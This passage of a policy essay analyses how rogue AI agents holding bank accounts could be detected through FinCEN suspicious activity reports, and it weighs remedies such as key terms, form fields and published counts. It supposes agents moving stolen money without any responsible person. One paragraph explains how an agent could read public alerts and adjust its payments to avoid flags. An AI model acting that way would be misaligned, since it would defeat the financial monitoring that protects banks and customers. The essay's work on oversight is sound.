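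The averages also combine agents that have very different chances of being reported. Suppose 100 of the 600 accounts at reporting institutions move stolen money. Monitoring flags 80 of them, and staff report 32. The other 500 accounts earn money honestly. Monitoring flags 40 of them, and staff report four. The total is still 36 reports, but they cover 32% of the accounts that move stolen money and under 1% of the honest ones. Silence is therefore much weaker evidence about agents that support themselves by honest work.

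### What the silence is worth

Let *p* be the probability someone gives, before considering the silence, to the existence of a substantial population of rogue agents with accounts. Let *q* be the chance that such a population would have produced a public signal by now. If false alarms never happen, the probability after silence is

*p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*).

The top of the fraction is the chance that the agents exist and the public hears nothing, and the bottom is the total chance that the public hears nothing. For someone who starts at 20%, silence lowers the probability to about 19% if *q* is 5%, and to about 5% if *q* is 80%. For someone who starts at 50%, it falls to about 49% or 17%. So people who disagree about how common rogue agents are should still disagree after years of silence, unless they have reason to think *q* is high.

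*q* can easily be low. Suppose each sighting has a 5% chance of reaching an analyst who realises what it might mean, and the public then has a 30% chance of hearing about it. With 3.6 sightings on average, the chance that at least one reaches such an analyst is about 17%, if their chances are independent. Multiplying by 30% gives a *q* of about 5%.

If filers named the agent in all 36 reports, an analyst would almost certainly have something to notice, and the chance of an analyst noticing it would rise from 17% to 83%. But *q* would rise only to 25%, because most of what analysts noticed would stay inside the government. If FinCEN published everything its analysts noticed but filers still named only one agent in ten, *q* would be 17%. Both changes together would raise *q* to 83%, so each change would raise it much more if the other were also made.

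Long silence is weaker evidence than it might seem. Even if each year brought an independent 5% chance of a signal, ten silent years would lower a 20% probability only to about 13%. And the years aren't independent, because the same missing key term and the same habits of secrecy would suppress the signal every year. Silence in December 2026 is also weak evidence about agents that opened accounts this year, since FinCEN's counts often appear more than a year after the activity.

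If a FinCEN analyst searched the database for AI agents and found none, the analyst would have better evidence than the public, because it would not depend on what gets published. But the search would miss every agent that a filer had described as an unknown suspect.

### Why a rise in reports would be ambiguous

A sudden increase in reports that mention AI agents would attract attention, but it could have several causes besides rogue agents.

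Lawful use is the most obvious source of reports that name an agent. If, again for illustration, five million customers let agents run their accounts and one in 10,000 of these accounts led to such a report each year, there would be 500 reports a year. Lawful use growing by half would add 250 reports, while rogue accounts doubling from 1,000 to 2,000 would add three or four.

Labelling habits can also change quickly. Reports on elder exploitation quadrupled between 2013 and 2017. The Office for Victims of Crime's *Financial institutions report widespread elder financial abuse* lists a growing number of older adults, more exploitation, and the new category on the form as possible reasons. Nobody has established how much each contributed.

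A few institutions can move the total by themselves, as with the smuggling reports. *Follow the Money* (Rust, 2026), a Consumer Federation of America paper, notes that two banks filed 33% of the elder exploitation reports in the year to June 2023. *More SARs, not better ones* (Butler, 2026) makes the same point about reports in general, noting that the average community bank files fewer than one a week, while the largest institutions file more than 500 a day.

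New guidance would have a similar effect, since an alert on AI agents would make bank staff look for them. Report counts in the first year after the alert would therefore mostly reflect how many banks had read it.

Once false alarms are possible, a signal also needs its own formula. If *f* is the chance of a public signal when there is no population of rogue agents, the probability after a signal is

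*pq* / (*pq* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If *q* and *f* are both 5%, a signal leaves a 20% probability unchanged. If *q* is 25% and *f* is still 5%, a signal raises that probability to about 56%. False alarms could easily arise, because an assistant that misread its owner's request could look like a rogue agent to a bank.

One verified case would be better evidence than a doubling in the number of reports. Investigators would need to show that the same server or wallet was behind accounts at several banks, and that nobody was directing the payments. A rise in reports would also be stronger evidence if it occurred at banks that hadn't changed their instructions to staff.

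### Five possible remedies

A proposal like the table's fourth remedy already exists, though it concerns scams and not AI. The other remedies are suggestions extrapolated from what FinCEN and banks have done on other subjects.

| Remedy | Who could act | Is a new law necessary? | What it would repair | What it would leave broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A key term for AI agents | FinCEN, by issuing an alert | No | Filers rarely name agents, and analysts can't easily find the reports that do | Missed and dismissed alerts, self-hosted wallets |
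| A form field for automated operation | FinCEN, by revising the form | No, but FinCEN must justify the paperwork | Filers don't consider whether software ran the account | The same, and agents that staff can't recognise |
| Regular published counts | FinCEN | No | The public can't see what the database holds | Reports without a label, and doubt about who controlled the agent |
| A standing referral to a government AI body | FinCEN and the AI body | Probably not for anonymised findings, possibly for the reports themselves | FinCEN's analysts may not know how agents behave | Reports that don't mention an agent |
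| Publication of underlying facts | Any bank or industry association | No | Dismissed alerts and blocked logins never reach FinCEN | Self-hosted wallets, and agents that banks can't detect |

### A key term

A key term is the quickest remedy. FinCEN introduced seven between January and July 2026, according to its list, including one for fraud against child nutrition programs in Minnesota, so a subject doesn't have to be large or national to get one.

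According to regreport.info's *Reports of suspected fraud using deepfake media* (2024), FinCEN's deepfake alert asked filers to add any other key terms that described the underlying crime. Filers could follow this model for agents, using one term for account takeover and another for what appeared to carry it out. Analysts could then distinguish cases involving agents from ordinary thefts.

The main objection is that filers would apply the label falsely. Many banks can't tell whether a customer is directing an agent, as Mills's sources admitted, so a filer who used the term would often be guessing. FinCEN could reduce the harm by asking filers to state their evidence and whether the bank had reached a person who accepted responsibility for the agent. A report with the note "logins from a data centre, customer not contacted" would then carry little weight, and less than one with the note "three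 attempts to find anyone behind the account failed".

FinCEN has tried sorting reports in this way for cannabis, which many states allow but federal law generally prohibits. GAO's *Banking Services* (2026) describes the three labels that FinCEN introduced in 2014. A bank writes "Marijuana Limited" if the business seems to follow state law and raises no federal enforcement priority, "Marijuana Priority" if it seems to break state law or raise such a priority, and "Marijuana Termination" if the bank is ending the relationship. About 80% of the reports carry the "Limited" label, according to *Cannabis Banking* by Harris Sliwoski, a law firm that advises the industry.

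Copying the "limited" label for AI agents would be a mistake. Banks must report even compliant cannabis businesses because the money comes from a federal crime, but no federal law bars customers from having software pay their rent. A label for lawful agents would fill the database with reports on ordinary people and could make banks reluctant to serve them. Some institutions told GAO they avoid cannabis customers partly because of the compliance work, and one said filing repeated reports might attract regulators' scrutiny. Cannabis business owners described sudden account closures, and two said they paid $100,000 or more a year in account fees.

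An alert on agents should therefore say plainly that using an agent is no reason to file a report. The term would apply only to activity that a bank already had to report. This would protect lawful users fairly well, though a cautious bank might still close their accounts.

FinCEN's alerts are public, so an agent could read the warning signs and avoid them. The deepfake alert lists device data that don't match a customer's identity documents, and new accounts that quickly send many payments to gambling sites or crypto exchanges. An agent could slow its payments and choose other payees. But an agent that rents servers by the hour can't easily stop paying for them, so waiting costs it money. FinCEN could also keep the public alert general and give banks the details through FinCEN Exchange, its partnership with industry, though that would reach fewer banks. Human criminals can read the alerts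 too, and FinCEN evidently thinks they are still worth publishing.

### A field for automated operation

A key term works only if the filer has already considered that an agent might be involved. The form could include a field where every filer marks "yes", "no" or "unknown" for whether software appeared to operate the account.

The box for elder exploitation shows how a dedicated field can make reports easier to study. FinCEN issued an advisory on the subject in 2011 and added the category when it introduced electronic filing in 2013. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB publishes report on elder abuse based on newly available SARs data* (2019) explains that this made the data available to the CFPB, which analysed 180,000 reports involving more than $6 billion. The public still had to wait about six years after the box was added for the study.

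Banks would object to the extra work, and FinCEN would have to respond. The Paperwork Reduction Act requires it to estimate how long its forms take to complete. If the new question took one minute, it would add 80,000 hours a year across all filers, or about 40 full-time jobs. A minute is less than 0.1% of the roughly 21 hours that banks say they spend on each report. If staff had to spend half an hour requesting login records before answering, the question would add 2.4 million hours a year, or about 1,200 jobs. FinCEN should therefore let filers answer "unknown" without investigating further.

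Adding a question to every report would also come at a bad time. FinCEN presents its April 2026 proposal on compliance programs as a way of "reducing unnecessary burden", and a new question would seem to add burden.

A field would also produce more false labels than a key term, because every filer would have to answer it. If staff wrongly ticked "yes" on one report in a thousand, they would create 4,800 false sightings a year, compared with at most 36 true ones in the illustration. Many of the 4,800 would involve the simple programs that criminals use to test stolen passwords. The field would be more useful as a filter that analysts combine with IP addresses and wallets than as a standalone published number.

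### Published counts

FinCEN could publish the number of reports that carry a label for AI agents without writing a full trend analysis first. Between 2000 and 2013, it published a review of suspicious activity reports twice a year, according to Thomson Reuters (2023), and since 2017 its website has had a database of statistics. FinCEN updates these statistics monthly and says they come solely from the data that filers enter on the form. A new field could therefore be added to the database with little extra effort. A key term might need a separate count, as cannabis did.

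The cannabis counts also show that such a series can lapse. FinCEN seemed to abandon its quarterly figures in 2022, then published new ones that ran to December 2024. Harris Sliwoski attributes the publications to freedom-of-information requests. If that is right, FinCEN has released totals on request even though the law probably lets it refuse, so a researcher could reasonably ask for a count of reports that mention AI agents.

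A published count of zero would be far more informative than the present silence if filers had a label and used it. In the earlier illustration, suppose a key term led half of the 36 filers to name the agent, and FinCEN published whatever its analysts noticed. Then *q* would be about 59%, and silence would lower a 20% probability to about 9%. Either change alone would lower it only to about 17%.

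Readers could easily misuse a count that wasn't zero. EconoTimes reports that FinCEN attached a warning to its recent $8 billion figure for payments directed by foreign agents, because such totals can include lawful activity and don't confirm that any crime occurred. A count of agent reports would need the same warning and the number of institutions that filed them, so that readers could see whether one bank was responsible for most of the change. FinCEN would also have to withhold very small numbers for particular states or types of business, because they might reveal a single report.

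Butler also points out that about 15% of filings are follow-up reports on activity a bank has already reported, and that FinCEN's published trends leave them out. An agent that stayed active for a year might therefore appear in five reports but be counted once. This is the right way to count accounts, but it would hide how long they lasted.

Like the FBI's first count of AI complaints, a first count from FinCEN would probably miss many cases, and some of its labels would be wrong.

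### A referral to people who study agents

Under a standing referral, FinCEN would forward cases in which banks had found signs of an AI agent but no responsible person. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would help assess what was behind the activity.

Rust proposes something similar for scams. The CFPB already receives some reports from FinCEN and has used them to publish studies of fraud, but it can't use them as evidence in its own enforcement cases. Rust wants FinCEN to share more reports and the CFPB to be free to use them. Banks can't send the CFPB information from the reports directly, and Rust thinks regulators would have to issue guidance making clear that such sharing is lawful. Rust supports the idea by claiming that only 4% of reports ever go to law enforcement. That is probably a misreading of the Bank Policy Institute's figure for how often investigators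 contact banks about a report, but the case for sharing doesn't depend on the claim.

The CFPB's studies show that an agency outside law enforcement can turn secret reports into public findings. CAISI would find it harder to get the reports, but it could do much of the work with the names removed, because the timing of logins, the text of support chats and the pattern of payments matter more than the customer's identity.

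Lawful users would have reason to worry about a second agency reading their bank's suspicions. FinCEN could limit referrals to cases in which the bank had tried and failed to find anyone responsible, which would exclude nearly all personal assistants. It should also bar CAISI from passing the cases to AI companies, which might otherwise learn about their own customers. Sending information from CAISI to FinCEN raises fewer concerns. If CAISI learned of a server or wallet that a rogue agent had used, it could give the address to FinCEN, whose analysts would have the confirmed starting point they otherwise lack.

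### What banks could publish themselves

Banks can avoid most of the chain by publishing the underlying facts. A bank can count accounts where staff dismissed the alert or its systems blocked an agent at login, which it would not normally report to FinCEN. Morgan Stanley's statement that it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms would be more informative if the bank had also said how many agents of any kind it had detected, because finding thousands of agents and no rogue ones would show that it can detect agents.

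An industry association could ask all its members the same questions and publish only the combined answers. The most useful questions would be how many accounts appeared to be run by software, for how many of those the bank reached someone who accepted responsibility, and for how many it tried and failed. The last number would be a closer measure of rogue agents than any count of reports, although it would also include accounts run by criminals who didn't respond to the bank.

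This would take staff time, which banks would have to pay for even though the law doesn't require the work. They could limit the work to a sample of accounts. Combined figures would do little to help agents avoid detection, as long as banks didn't explain how they found the accounts.

Banks already collect login data to prevent fraud, so they can count agents without watching customers more closely. But counting gives them a new reason to classify customers by how they bank, and a bank could close accounts on that basis. An association could ask members to keep the survey data away from staff who decide on account closures.

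According to Mills, banks are planning for the "day after" a serious incident with an AI agent, so they can quickly secure accounts or restore customers' access. In the same planning, they could decide which facts they would make public and settle the legal questions before an incident happens.
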